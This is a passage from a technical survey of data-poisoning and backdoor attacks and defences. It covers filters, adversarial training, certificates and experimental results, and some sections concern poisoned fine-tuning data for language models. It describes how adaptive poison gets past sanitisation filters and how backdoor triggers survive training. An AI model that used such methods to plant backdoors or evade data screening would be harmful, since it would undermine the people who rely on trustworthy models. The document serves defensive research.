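Manoj and Blum measure this spare room with a quantity they call memorisation capacity. Take a true classifier *h\**, a class of models *H* and a data distribution *D*. The capacity is the largest *k* for which there are *k* non-overlapping sets of inputs *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ such that, for every choice of labels *b*₁, …, *b*ₖ, some model *h* in *H* satisfies

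$$h(x)=b_i \;\text{ for all } x\in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[h(x)=h^*(x)\big]=1$$

A model with capacity *k* can learn *k* arbitrary extra rules and still classify all ordinary data correctly. For backdoors, capacity is measured over the sets of inputs an attacker can reach by adding a trigger to examples of the non-target class. If this capacity is at least one, a successful attack exists, and a capacity of *k* lets the attacker plant *k* backdoors at once. If it is zero, no attack can succeed under the paper's definition.

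A linear classifier with *d* inputs has a capacity of at least *d* − *s* when the data vary in only *s* directions. For example, if the same 100 of 784 pixels are black in every digit image, the classifier has room for at least 100 backdoors. When the data fill the whole input space, a linear classifier can have no spare capacity, because any trigger moves an example to a point where clean data already determine the label.

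The number of poisoned examples the attack needs depends on the complexity of the model class and the success rate the attacker wants, but not on the amount of clean data. Collecting more clean data therefore lowers the poisoning rate but does not stop the attack. If *d* is large enough compared with *s*, the attacker does not need to know the data, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to all the data and so works as a trigger. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025), a doctoral thesis, proves this under a slightly weaker condition on *d*.

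Manoj and Blum calculate the capacity only for simple model classes. A large image network presumably has plenty of it.

### Robust training loss as a sign of poison

A faint trigger creates a conflict that adversarial training can expose. Let *P* be the set of changes the attacker might make to an input, including no change at all. The robust loss of a model *h* on a training set *S* is the share of examples that it gets wrong after the worst of these changes:

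$$R(h,S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\;\max_{p\in P}\;\mathbf{1}\big[h(p(x))\neq y\big]$$

Suppose 10% of the training set is poison, and the clean examples split evenly between the two classes. A model that has learned the backdoor misclassifies every clean non-target example once the inner maximisation adds the trigger. These examples make up 45% of the set, so the model's robust loss is at least 45%. A model that classifies every example correctly, with or without the trigger, has a robust loss of 10%, because its predictions differ from the labels only on the poison. Minimising the robust loss therefore favours the model without the backdoor, and the remaining 10% loss indicates a problem with the data.

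Manoj and Blum turn this into a procedure. The defender finds the model with the lowest robust loss on the whole training set, keeps it if that loss is below a small threshold, and otherwise rejects the dataset as corrupted. They prove that, with enough clean data, the defender either gets a model that resists the backdoor or rejects the data, with high probability. The proof assumes that:

- some model in the class classifies every clean example correctly under every change in *P*;
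- the defender knows *P*, and it contains the real trigger;
- the defender can find the model with the lowest robust loss;
- a low robust loss on enough training data carries over to new data.

They tried the procedure on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The trigger was an X in the top-left corner. Both the trigger and the perturbations used in adversarial training were limited to 0.3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They approximated the robust loss with 40 steps of PGD. The table shows the results for a target label of zero.

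| Poison in training set | Training robust loss | Ordinary training error | Attack success, adversarial training | Attack success, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0% | 100% |
| 15% | 0.24 | 0.17 | 1% | 100% |
| 20% | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0% | 100% |
| 30% | 0.41 | 0.33 | 5% | 100% |

The two middle columns are for the adversarially trained network. Its robust loss on the training data rises with the share of poison, and results were similar for the other nine target labels. With ordinary training, the poison couldn't be detected from either measure, because training error was 1% with or without it and robust loss was 100% even on clean data.

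The size of the rise fits the explanation. If a network has robust loss *r* on clean data and gets all the poison "wrong", then a share *q* of poison should raise its loss to *q* + (1 − *q*)*r*. With *r* = 0.09, this predicts losses of 0.14, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.36 for the four poisoned sets. These are close to the measured values except at 30%.

### Turning a filter into a robust learner, and back

One direction of the equivalence turns a filter into a robust learner. The defender filters the training set and then minimises the robust loss on what is left. Manoj and Blum prove that this works when poison makes up at most a third of the data, the filter keeps nearly all the clean examples, and some model has a low robust loss on the filtered set. The proof relies mainly on the fact that deleting a small share of the clean examples changes any model's average loss on them by no more than about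 that share. So a model that does well on the filtered set also does well on the full clean set, and therefore on new data.

Going the other way, suppose the defender has a learning algorithm that produces a robust model even when some of its training data are poisoned. They can build a filter from it:

1. Minimise the robust loss on the whole set. If the loss is low, keep everything.
2. Otherwise, split the set at random into two halves.
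3. Train a robust model on each half.
4. Let each model classify the half it did not see, and delete every example where its answer differs from the label.

A robust model classifies a poisoned example correctly despite the trigger, so its prediction differs from the false label and the filter deletes the example. The filter keeps most clean examples because the model rarely misclassifies them. Suppose the set has 60,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, and each model is wrong 1% of the time on both clean and triggered inputs. The filter then removes about 5,940 of the 6,000 poisoned examples and 540 of the 54,000 clean ones, so about 0.1% of the remaining examples are poisoned. The proof covers poisoning rates up to one sixth. It requires a learning algorithm that tolerates twice the actual rate, partly because a random split can put more poisoned examples in one half than the other.

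This procedure would miss clean-label poison, since a model that classifies it correctly agrees with its label.

The equivalence makes neither defence redundant. When Manoj and Blum construct a robust learner from a filter, they still run robust training after filtering, so they prove that the combination is sufficient. In the other direction, they assume an algorithm that learns robustly from poisoned data, but they do not show that adversarial training is such an algorithm for deep networks.

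The proven equivalence concerns how much data the defender needs. It extends to computing time only if the defender can efficiently minimise the robust loss on a finite training set, because both conversions include that step. Efficient methods exist for linear classifiers when *P* is a suitable convex set of small additions to the input. For deep networks, PGD only approximates the inner maximum, and training may not find the best parameters.

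### When clean data already give a high robust loss

Manoj and Blum chose MNIST because a network can be fairly robust on its clean version, but most image tasks are harder. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust loss of about 54% (45.8% robust accuracy) with no poison in its training set. A rule that rejects any dataset with a robust loss above a few per cent would therefore reject clean CIFAR-10.

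The defender could instead look for a rise above the normal level. By the formula above, a share *q* of poison raises the loss by *q*(1 − *r*). At 5% poison, that is 4.6 percentage points on MNIST and 2.3 points when *r* is 54%. (The 54% comes from test images, and training loss may be lower.) Mądry and colleagues' result moved by 4.2 points when they changed the number of PGD steps in the test from seven to twenty, so a difference in procedure could easily hide the poison. At 1% poison, the expected rise is about 0.9 points on MNIST and under half a point when *r* is 54%. Both are less than the sampling error of up to 2 points in Manoj and Blum's estimates.

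A high robust loss is therefore evidence of poison only if the defender knows what loss the same network, budget and training schedule produce on clean data of the same kind. The ordinary training error of an adversarially trained network might be a better signal. In the MNIST trial it rose from 2% to 7% when 5% of the data was poisoned, and on CIFAR-10 it should start lower than the robust loss. But both signals depend on the network misclassifying the poisoned examples, and a large network trained for long enough may memorise their false labels.

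### Triggers outside the budget

The X in the MNIST trial was within the perturbation budget, so adversarial training could, in effect, add it to clean digits and teach the network to ignore it. A yellow Post-it changes pixels by far more than a small budget allows, so adversarial training never includes a correctly labelled stop sign with anything like a yellow square on it.

There is then no conflict to detect, because the network can robustly classify signs with the square as speed limits and all other signs correctly, within the budget. Its robust loss on the poisoned set can be as low as on clean data, or lower if the trigger makes the poison easy to classify. A defender who follows the procedure would accept the dataset and deploy a model with a working backdoor. Triggers survive adversarial training in some experiments.

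To fix this by adding stickers to *P*, the defender has to guess their possible sizes, shapes and colours, and a large enough sticker hides the sign and so changes its true class. A larger *P* also makes it harder for any model to reach a low robust loss on clean data, which weakens the signal again. Filters based on a network's activations don't depend on the trigger being faint, so they are most useful for the attacks this theory doesn't cover.

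### Small changes to every training example

Adversarial training has a firmer guarantee against another kind of poisoning, which *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) calls a delusive attack. The attacker slightly alters training inputs but leaves their labels correct, aiming to ruin accuracy on ordinary inputs. If the attacker has altered every example, even a perfect filter would leave nothing to train on.

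Let *D* be the original data and *D̂* the altered data, with no input moved by more than ε. Tao and colleagues prove that for any model

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{(\hat x,y)\sim \hat D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,\hat x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The left side is the ordinary loss on the original data, and the right side is what adversarial training minimises on the altered data. To see why the inequality holds, suppose the attacker changes a pixel from 120 to 126. A defender with a budget of 8 trains against every value from 118 to 134, including the original 120. The loss on the original image therefore can't be higher than the worst loss in that range.

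The guarantee fails if the defender's budget is smaller than the attacker's, because the original image may then lie outside the range. If the defender's budget is too large, the bound still holds but may be far above the true loss.

In their CIFAR-10 tests, a network trained normally on clean data was 94.6% accurate. Five of six delusive attacks cut this to below 16%, and the sixth cut it to 61.4%. One attack, which added the same faint random pattern to every image in a class, cut accuracy to 10.1%, about the same as guessing. With adversarial training, accuracy was between 82.8% and 86.7% under all six attacks, compared with 85.2% when the training data were clean. Adding random noise of the same size during training helped very little, so the search for worst-case perturbations matters.

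Tao and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model of the data. One strong feature has an average of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and *d* weak features have averages of η and −η. The attacker shifts each weak feature by 2η, so that its average matches the wrong class. The best ordinary classifier for the altered data treats the weak features as evidence against the class they indicate in clean data. On clean data, its average score in favour of the right answer is proportional to 1 − *d*η². With η = 0.01, this reaches zero at 10,000 weak features, where the classifier is no better than chance. A shift of 2η is too small to reverse the strong feature, and the best robust linear classifier uses only that feature.

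The theorem's guarantee is weak when the robust loss is high. For a network with a robust loss of 54%, the theorem guarantees an ordinary error of at most 54%, although the error in these tests was around 15%. The theorem also doesn't cover backdoors, because the left side of the inequality measures only the loss on ordinary data.

### A certificate for removing outliers

A certificate is a proven limit on the damage any attack of a given kind can do to a particular system. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculate one for a defender who removes outliers and then trains on the rest. They assume the attacker knows the clean data and the filter, and adds poisoned examples to raise the overall error.

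Call the clean training set *D*ᶜ, with *n* examples, and let 𝓕 be the set of all examples the filter would let through. If the attacker adds *qn* examples, the worst possible test loss is roughly at most

$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D^c} L(\theta,x,y)\;+\;q\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}L(\theta,x,y)\Big]$$

This follows from comparing the defender's final model with any other model θ. Poison that passes the filter can add at most *q* times the worst loss in 𝓕 to θ's total. The defender's model minimises the total loss on clean data and surviving poison, so its total is no higher than θ's. Since losses are never negative, its loss on the clean data alone is no higher than its total. The limit is approximate because it assumes that test loss is close to training loss and that the filter doesn't remove clean examples that matter.

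Steinhardt and colleagues compute the limit by repeatedly finding the most damaging example that passes the filter and adjusting the model to fit it. Together, these examples form an actual attack, which shows how close the limit is to the worst case.

They applied this to support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with the widest possible gap, and to the sphere and slab filters together. When the filter knew the true class centres, they could certify an error of at most 7% for telling ones from sevens and 10% for telling dogs from fish, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. No attack they tried pushed the error above 4%. Film reviews were much easier to attack. Poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter again knew the true centres. The reviews had 89,527 distinct words as features, many of them irrelevant to whether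 a review was positive, which gave the attacker many ways to get poison past the filter.

A real defender has to estimate the centres from poisoned data. When the poison equalled 30% of the clean data, the attacker could shift these estimates and raise the error on ones and sevens from 1% to 40%. At 5% or less, the certificate still held.

The calculation needs the clean data, so it is a way to compare filters at the design stage. It requires a convex loss, one with no false minima where training could get stuck, so it does not cover deep networks. It limits only overall error, so it cannot rule out a backdoor. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes attacks on filters and leaves open whether this method can cover filters based on training loss.

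### The cost of finding the best subset

A defender could look for the subset of the data that gives the best model instead of filtering first. *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2021) shows that this is hard even for a very simple SVM, which separates a single group of points from the origin. Given *n* points, the defender must discard *z* of them so that the rest lie as far as possible to one side of the origin.

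The proof that the problem is NP-complete encodes a logic puzzle as a set of points. Each true-or-false variable becomes a pair of opposite points. A good solution must discard one point from each pair, and that choice sets the variable's value. Each condition in the puzzle becomes another point, which lies on the correct side only if the chosen values satisfy the condition. An algorithm that always found the best subset quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

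The proof also rules out a fast method that can get arbitrarily close to the best answer with running time that grows only moderately as the required accuracy rises. It doesn't rule out a fast method that always gets within a fixed margin, such as 10%, because the gap between solvable and unsolvable puzzles shrinks as they get bigger. The proof concerns the hardest possible datasets, so a filter may still do well on ordinary ones. Ding and colleagues recommend DBSCAN, a filter that keeps points in dense regions. They prove that the amount of clean data it needs depends on how many directions the data actually vary in, not on the number of raw features.

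### Limits on every model that training could produce

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies neural networks by computing a range for each parameter at every training step. The range contains every value the parameter could have reached if an attacker had altered up to a given number of training examples. If all models within the final ranges give an input the same answer, no such attack could have changed that answer.

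If a training step averages one parameter's gradients over 100 examples, with each gradient limited to between −1 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, two poisoned examples can shift the average by at most 4/100 and the parameter by at most 0.004. The range of possible parameter values widens over many steps, partly because uncertain parameters make the gradients of clean examples uncertain too. Larger batches keep the range narrower because poisoned examples make up a smaller share of each batch.

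Treating every parameter separately is quick but pessimistic, since it assumes the attacker can do the worst to all of them at once. In a toy problem with 128 examples, ten parameters and one flipped label, the quick method took 2.2 seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 340. An exact formulation of the training process reduced the total width to 15 but took 54 minutes. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) is a more recent paper on exact certificates.

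The guarantees hold only if the order of the data, the starting parameters and the training settings stay fixed. They are also weak when there are many classes. On MNIST with flipped labels, an older method that trains 3,000 separate models on different parts of the data certified more predictions than the new method in every test, but took about 20 hours instead of seconds.

This method can cover poisoning and evasion together, and of those discussed here it comes closest to a certificate for both threats. Sosnin and colleagues tested it on a network that classifies retinal scans as normal or abnormal, which they trained robustly before fine-tuning it on data that might be poisoned. Even with no poison, allowing test-time changes of 0.009 brought certified accuracy on triggered inputs below 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing between two classes. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a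 change of 0.009 is about 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, or a quarter of the budget Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The network's real accuracy under attack may be higher than the certified figure.

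## Experiments on filtering alone

The certificate that Steinhardt, Koh and Liang computed in 2017 guaranteed low error on images of digits but gave only a weak guarantee for text. The same researchers then designed poisoned data to get past five filters at once, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018; journal version 2022).

### Five filters and an attacker who plans for them

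Two of the five were the sphere and slab filters. The loss filter trains a model on all the data and drops the examples the model fits worst, whereas ABL singles out those it fits best. The SVD filter drops examples that lie outside the few main directions in which the data vary, and the nearest-neighbour filter drops examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. Each filter removed 5% of each class, and the defender trained a linear SVM on the rest.

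Koh and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure, wanted to raise the overall error, and could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data. They ran the filters one at a time and scored each attack against whichever filter limited it most.

| Data | Clean training examples | Features | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
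| Enron emails (spam or not) | 4,137 | 5,116 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews (positive or not) | 25,000 | 89,527 | 12% | 29% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten ones and sevens | 13,007 | 784 | 1% | almost unchanged |

On the Enron data, 3% is about 124 emails. They raised a spam detector's error rate from one email in 33 to almost one in four. One of the three attacks needed 27 seconds on two processor cores to compute poison that produced an error of 17%, although another took almost five hours.

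These conditions favour the attacker. Few real attackers know the test set. The poisoned "emails" are also lists of word counts that need not correspond to any readable message, so a person might notice them. The models were linear, and Koh and colleagues leave open whether the same attacks would work on neural networks, where training can reach many different solutions.

### How organised poison can look normal

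Anomaly detection suits accidental errors, which are independent of one another. An attacker can coordinate poisoned examples, which undermines the anomaly score.

Poisoned examples can change what a filter treats as normal. An example far from all the clean data still passes the nearest-neighbour filter if five similar examples are close to it. A tight group can also pull one of the SVD filter's main directions towards itself, and it pushes the model behind the loss filter to fit the group well. Grouping need not limit the attacker. Koh and colleagues prove that for a two-class SVM, if the set of examples the filter allows is fixed and convex, any model an attacker can produce with many different poisoned examples is also reachable with copies of just two, one in each class.

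The sphere and slab filters are harder to shift, since 3% of the data can't move a class centre very far. But they have to accept ordinary variation, which leaves room for poison. Suppose each of 5,000 word counts in an ordinary email differs from the class average by about one unit. The sphere filter then has to accept emails about 71 units from the centre (the square root of 5,000). A poisoned email can differ by all 71 units in a single direction, where ordinary emails vary by only about one. The 124 poisoned emails can also all lie in the same direction, so their effects add up, whereas the differences among ordinary emails largely cancel out. The slab filter limits distance in only one direction and leaves thousands of others unrestricted.

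This may partly explain why text was easier to attack than digits. Koh and colleagues only speculate that the number of features and the overlap between classes matter.

Without the sphere filter, nothing would limit how far away the poison could lie, and so how much it could change the model. The slab filter visibly reduced the error on images. With 1% poison, the error was about 1% on ones and sevens and 5% on dogs and fish with the slab filter, but reached 4% and 8% without it. The nearest-neighbour and SVD filters added almost nothing.

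### Attacks that ignored the filters

None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters. Even with some improvements, the attack from their own 2017 paper raised the Enron error only to 10.0% against the loss filter, because it relies on high-loss examples, which that filter removes. When they changed the attack so that its poison would end up with a low loss, the error rose to 23.7%, roughly tripling the added error from 7 percentage points to 21.

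In further Enron tests, the attacker was wrong about how the defender would train the model. The defender either used a different loss function than the attacker expected or stopped after a single pass through the data. The loss filter then prevented much of the damage, but the attacks remained effective against the other four filters. Keeping the model secret can therefore help a filter whose score depends on the model, but it does little for one whose score depends only on where the examples lie. An attacker who is unsure of the model can also choose poison with a wider safety margin.

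### Two results for Anti-Backdoor Learning

Even when no one adapts the attack, results for the same filter can vary widely between experiments. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured an average attack success rate of 61.2% against Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) on CIFAR-10. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) measured 11.2% on the same dataset in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*. Li and colleagues, who introduced ABL, reported an average of 7.7%.

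The two later averages cover different sets of seven attacks, with four types appearing in both. Gao and colleagues' set includes three versions of the small patch, and Zhao and Wressnegger's includes three types that Gao and colleagues did not try.

| Attack | Poison, Gao and colleagues | Success against ABL | Poison, Zhao and Wressnegger | Success against ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch, false labels | 1% | 94.3% | 10% | 0.4% |
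| Small patch, correct labels | 1% | 0.0% | 5% | 0.8% |
| Second picture blended in | 5% | 47.7% | 10% | 6.6% |
| Slight warping of the image | 5% | 98.6% | 10% | 55.8% |

Over these four alone, the averages are 60.1% and 15.9%, so the choice of attacks accounts for only about 6 points of the 50-percentage-point gap between the published figures.

The poisoning rate is a more likely cause. ABL isolates 1% of the examples, which is 500 images. When 5,000 images are poisoned, it needs to find only the easiest tenth of them, but when 500 are poisoned, it misses one for every clean image it isolates. Loss also becomes less useful for telling poisoned images from clean ones when fewer are poisoned. Zhao and Wressnegger trained networks on data with the small patch and found a clear gap between the losses of clean and poisoned images at 10% poison, but the gap disappeared at 1%. Li and colleagues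 had already noticed that the loss on poisoned images falls faster when there are more of them.

But the poisoning rate can't be the whole explanation, because ABL completely stopped the correctly labelled patch at 1%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it also stopped one version of the small patch at 0.5%, while a smaller version succeeded 71.9% of the time.

The settings also differed. Zhao and Wressnegger kept ABL's original ones, but Gao and colleagues changed the loss threshold γ from 0.5 to 0. The loss is never negative, so with γ at zero the sign in ABL's first-stage objective never flips, and that stage becomes ordinary training. This removes the step that Li and colleagues added to keep the losses apart. Gao and colleagues made the change because it improved detection in their tests. If they are right, the change doesn't explain the poor result, and the original setting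 would have done even worse.

Their explanation is that ABL detected poison inaccurately and that training the network to misclassify the isolated images made it unstable. The clean accuracy results fit this explanation. In their tests, clean accuracy averaged 80.5% with ABL and 94.4% without a defence, while in Zhao and Wressnegger's it averaged 88.5% with ABL. The choice of network probably doesn't explain the difference between the two groups' results, since both used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

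No one changed the poisoning rate and the threshold separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Both groups also used ABL as a baseline for their own methods, which gave them little reason to tune it. The lower figure is a fair estimate for heavy poisoning with the original settings, but not for the more realistic threat of an attacker who controls 1% of the data.

### The same filters on other data

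A larger comparison found the same instability. Abad, Krček and colleagues (*SoK*, 2025) tested 15 backdoor defences in about 3,000 experiments, using five attacks, four types of network and three datasets. They kept every defence's default settings, which they say probably understates how well several of them work.

On CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate after filtering with spectral signatures was 41.4% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 95.3% at 20%. Part of the rise must come from the attacks, which get stronger with more poison. The default settings may also contribute, because they include a guess at the amount of poison, and a guess that suits one poisoning rate won't suit the other.

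Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the data, did badly on CIFAR-100. Models trained after this filtering were only about 12% accurate on clean images. On the larger ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, Metasift was the only defence that worked well, with attack success below 1% and clean accuracy of about 71%.

ABL's average clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.9% without poison to 17.9% at 20% poison, which supports Gao and colleagues' complaint about unstable training.

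A single run can also make a weak filter look good by chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated one small-patch attack ten times, the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences, although clean accuracy barely changed.

### Adaptive tests from 2025 and 2026

Of the 183 papers on backdoor defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed, only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. Recent tests with adaptive attackers give mixed results.

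The best result for a filter comes from *GradSentry* (2026), which screens data for fine-tuning language models by examining the gradient each example produces. The attacker knew the filter's score, how the defender sets its threshold and which model parameters it examines. On three question-answering datasets, the filter still found every poisoned example, and attack success fell from 66–100% to zero. On one dataset, though, the reported results imply that over 40% of the examples it removed were clean. The attacker had to keep the original trigger and target output, so a less restricted attacker might do better.

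*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a filter for text-summarisation data that looks for examples with an unusual influence on the model. When the attacker spread the poisoned examples evenly across the range of influence, the share that the filter found fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. A separate check on the finished models still identified every poisoned model, but narrowly, with a score of 8.1 against a threshold of 7.5.

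Other work is more pessimistic about filters. According to *TraceGuard* (2026), adaptive attacks have repeatedly reduced the differences that filters measure without becoming less successful. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), poisoned programs that closely resembled ordinary ones fooled malware detectors 97.9% of the time without a defence and an average of 88.5% to 93.1% of the time with existing defences. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which also tested filters built with knowledge of the exact attack, reports that poisoned data for language models can survive data-level defences.

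A verified clean set gives the attacker another target. Han and colleagues cite tests in which the performance of five defences that rely on such a set collapsed when less than 1% of the set was poisoned.

### The value of narrowing the attacker's choices

A defender can reply that a filter is still useful if it stops only the easiest and most damaging attacks, because the attacker then has to use one that is weaker, needs more resources or is easier to notice.

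Some evidence supports this. The sphere and slab filters kept the damage on ones and sevens close to zero even when the attacker knew about them. On Enron, the attack not adapted to the loss filter did only a third as much damage as the adapted one. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) describes an adaptive attack that varied the trigger's position and opacity. Many poisoned images got past the filter, but their triggers were weak, and the filter caught most of the images with strong triggers.

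How ABL should be judged depends on how the attacker chooses an attack. Its average result over several attacks applies to an attacker who picks one at random, but an informed attacker would pick whichever works best.

| ABL test | Average attack success | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 61.2% | 98.8% |
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 45.1% | 86.0% |
| Zhao and Wressnegger, CIFAR-10 | 11.2% | 55.8% |
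| Zhao and Wressnegger, German traffic signs | 44.1% | 100% |
| Zhao and Wressnegger, Tiny ImageNet | 14.5% | 100% |

In the first test, ABL almost eliminated two of the seven attacks, but the most effective remaining attack still worked nearly every time. On traffic signs, it almost eliminated three attacks, while three others succeeded at least 97% of the time. These included attacks that used blended and warped images, which an attacker might have preferred anyway because they are harder to notice than a bright patch.

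Average results can hide differences between targets as well as between attacks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, point out that studies of targeted poisoning usually average over randomly chosen target inputs, although some inputs are much easier to poison than others. They suggest that defenders identify the most vulnerable inputs in advance and protect those specifically, because targeted poison leaves no trace in the overall distribution of the data.

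Filtering is worth doing because it stops attackers who reuse a published attack without adapting it, and on some data it also limits those who do adapt. It is much harder to justify as the only defence, since an attacker who knows the filter could still raise a spam detector's error by 21 percentage points using 124 emails. Filtering is most useful when a second defence can deal with whatever gets through.

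## Experiments on adversarial training with poisoned data

Adversarial training is an obvious candidate for that second defence, since many security-critical models need it against evasion anyway. Some researchers found that it stopped nearly every backdoor, but others found that it made an attack that had mostly failed work almost every time.

### Backdoors that adversarial training strengthened

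Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned data, one normally and one adversarially. They put a small sticker in the bottom-right corner of half the training images in one class and left every label correct. This poisoned 5% of the training set for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes, and about 0.05% for ImageNet, which has 1,000. The perturbation budget was 0.3 for MNIST (on a scale from 0 to 1) and 8 for the other two (on a scale from 0 to 255).

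| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The sticker was a deliberately weak trigger. Earlier clean-label attacks used a second network to make the trigger easier to learn, but Weng and colleagues omitted this step so it wouldn't interfere with adversarial training. On ImageNet, the attack barely worked unless the defender used adversarial training.

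Adversarial training also raised the attack success rate when there was less poison or a smaller trigger. With 1% poison on CIFAR-10, the rate rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. With a single-pixel trigger and 5% poison, it rose from 31.1% to 69.8%. Interval bound propagation, a robust training method that calculates limits on how far a perturbation can move the network's output, raised the rate on MNIST from 36.3% to 92.4%. *Exposing Backdoors in Robust Machine Learning Models* (2020) also found robust models easy to poison, with an average attack success rate of 96% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of small clothing images.

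Weng and colleagues attribute the effect to the features each network relies on. An ordinary network uses many faint patterns that help to predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. Adversarial training makes these patterns useless, so the network relies instead on features that survive the perturbation. The sticker survives because it changes pixels by far more than 8, and it helps to predict the target class because during training it appears only on images of that class.

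This also explains why correct labels matter. An ordinary network can recognise a correctly labelled dog by its natural features, so it has little need to learn the trigger. Turner and colleagues therefore altered their poisoned images to make the natural features harder to use. Adversarial training does something similar to every image, so the attacker no longer has to. With dirty-label poison, an ordinary network already needs the trigger to explain the false label, and the attack usually works nearly every time, so adversarial training can hardly make it worse.

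The explanation also fits a trigger that people barely notice. Weng and colleagues removed the blue from a small patch of each poisoned image, and adversarial training raised the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. They describe this trigger as non-robust, but changing a pixel's blue value from 120 to 0 is 15 times the perturbation budget, so for the network the missing blue is as robust a feature as a sticker.

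### Doubts about calling it a trade-off

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), the reviewers accept the measurements but question the interpretation. One thought the effect was clearly real but called poisoning half of a class "not very realistic". Another objected that the explanation rested on little more than an example image, and still found it too preliminary after Weng and colleagues ran another experiment. This reviewer also thought it unfair to criticise a defence for not stopping an attack it wasn't designed for.

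The NeurIPS meta-review suggested a narrower claim, that robust networks pick up clean-label triggers more readily because they rely on different features from ordinary networks.

The narrower claim fits the data better, because a network's resistance to backdoors can change a great deal with little change in its resistance to evasion. When Weng and colleagues added denoising layers, which smooth a network's internal features, to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the backdoor attack's success rate rose from 64.1% to 99.6% while robust accuracy stayed at zero. Under a strict trade-off, the success rate would have risen only if robust accuracy had risen too. On MNIST, adding these layers to adversarial training cut the success rate from 67.2% to 20.8%, and robust accuracy fell by only 2.8 percentage points.

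### The budget and the type of perturbation

Gao and colleagues repeated the test with more kinds of trigger and adversarial training. They put a 3×3 checkerboard on 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, a tenth of Weng and colleagues' main poisoning rate, and kept the labels correct. With standard adversarial training, which limits the change to each pixel's value to a fixed budget, the attack's success rate rose with the budget and reached 100% at 12. At 16 it fell almost to zero, but by then clean accuracy was only about 70%.

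Spatial adversarial training, in which the inner attack shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values, worked much better against this trigger. Gao and colleagues suggest that such warping easily distorts a small patch, so the network can't depend on it. They also tried a trigger that covers the whole image, a faint picture of Hello Kitty, and compared adversarial perturbations with random ones that reduced clean accuracy by about the same amount.

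| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | ordinary | 94.8% | 100% |
| Checkerboard | random warping | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Checkerboard | spatial adversarial | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Hello Kitty | ordinary | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Hello Kitty | random noise | 86.9% | 56.9% |
| Hello Kitty | standard adversarial, budget 4 | 87.2% | 4.6% |

Neither method worked against both triggers. The Hello Kitty attack still succeeded about 80% of the time after spatial training, and standard training at moderate budgets made the checkerboard attack stronger.

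Adversarial training works better against the Hello Kitty trigger than the theory of the two defences would predict. In the 2023 journal version of their paper, Gao and colleagues give the picture an opacity of 10%, so it can change a pixel by up to 25, yet an adversarial training budget of 4 was enough to defeat it. A likely reason is that a faint pattern has to act through many pixels at once, and the inner attack can also change many pixels at once. Suppose the picture changes each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 8, and the network adds up the evidence from all of them. A budget of 4 can cancel half of that evidence. A checkerboard might change only 27 values, but by about 128 each, so the same budget would cancel only about 3% of its evidence.

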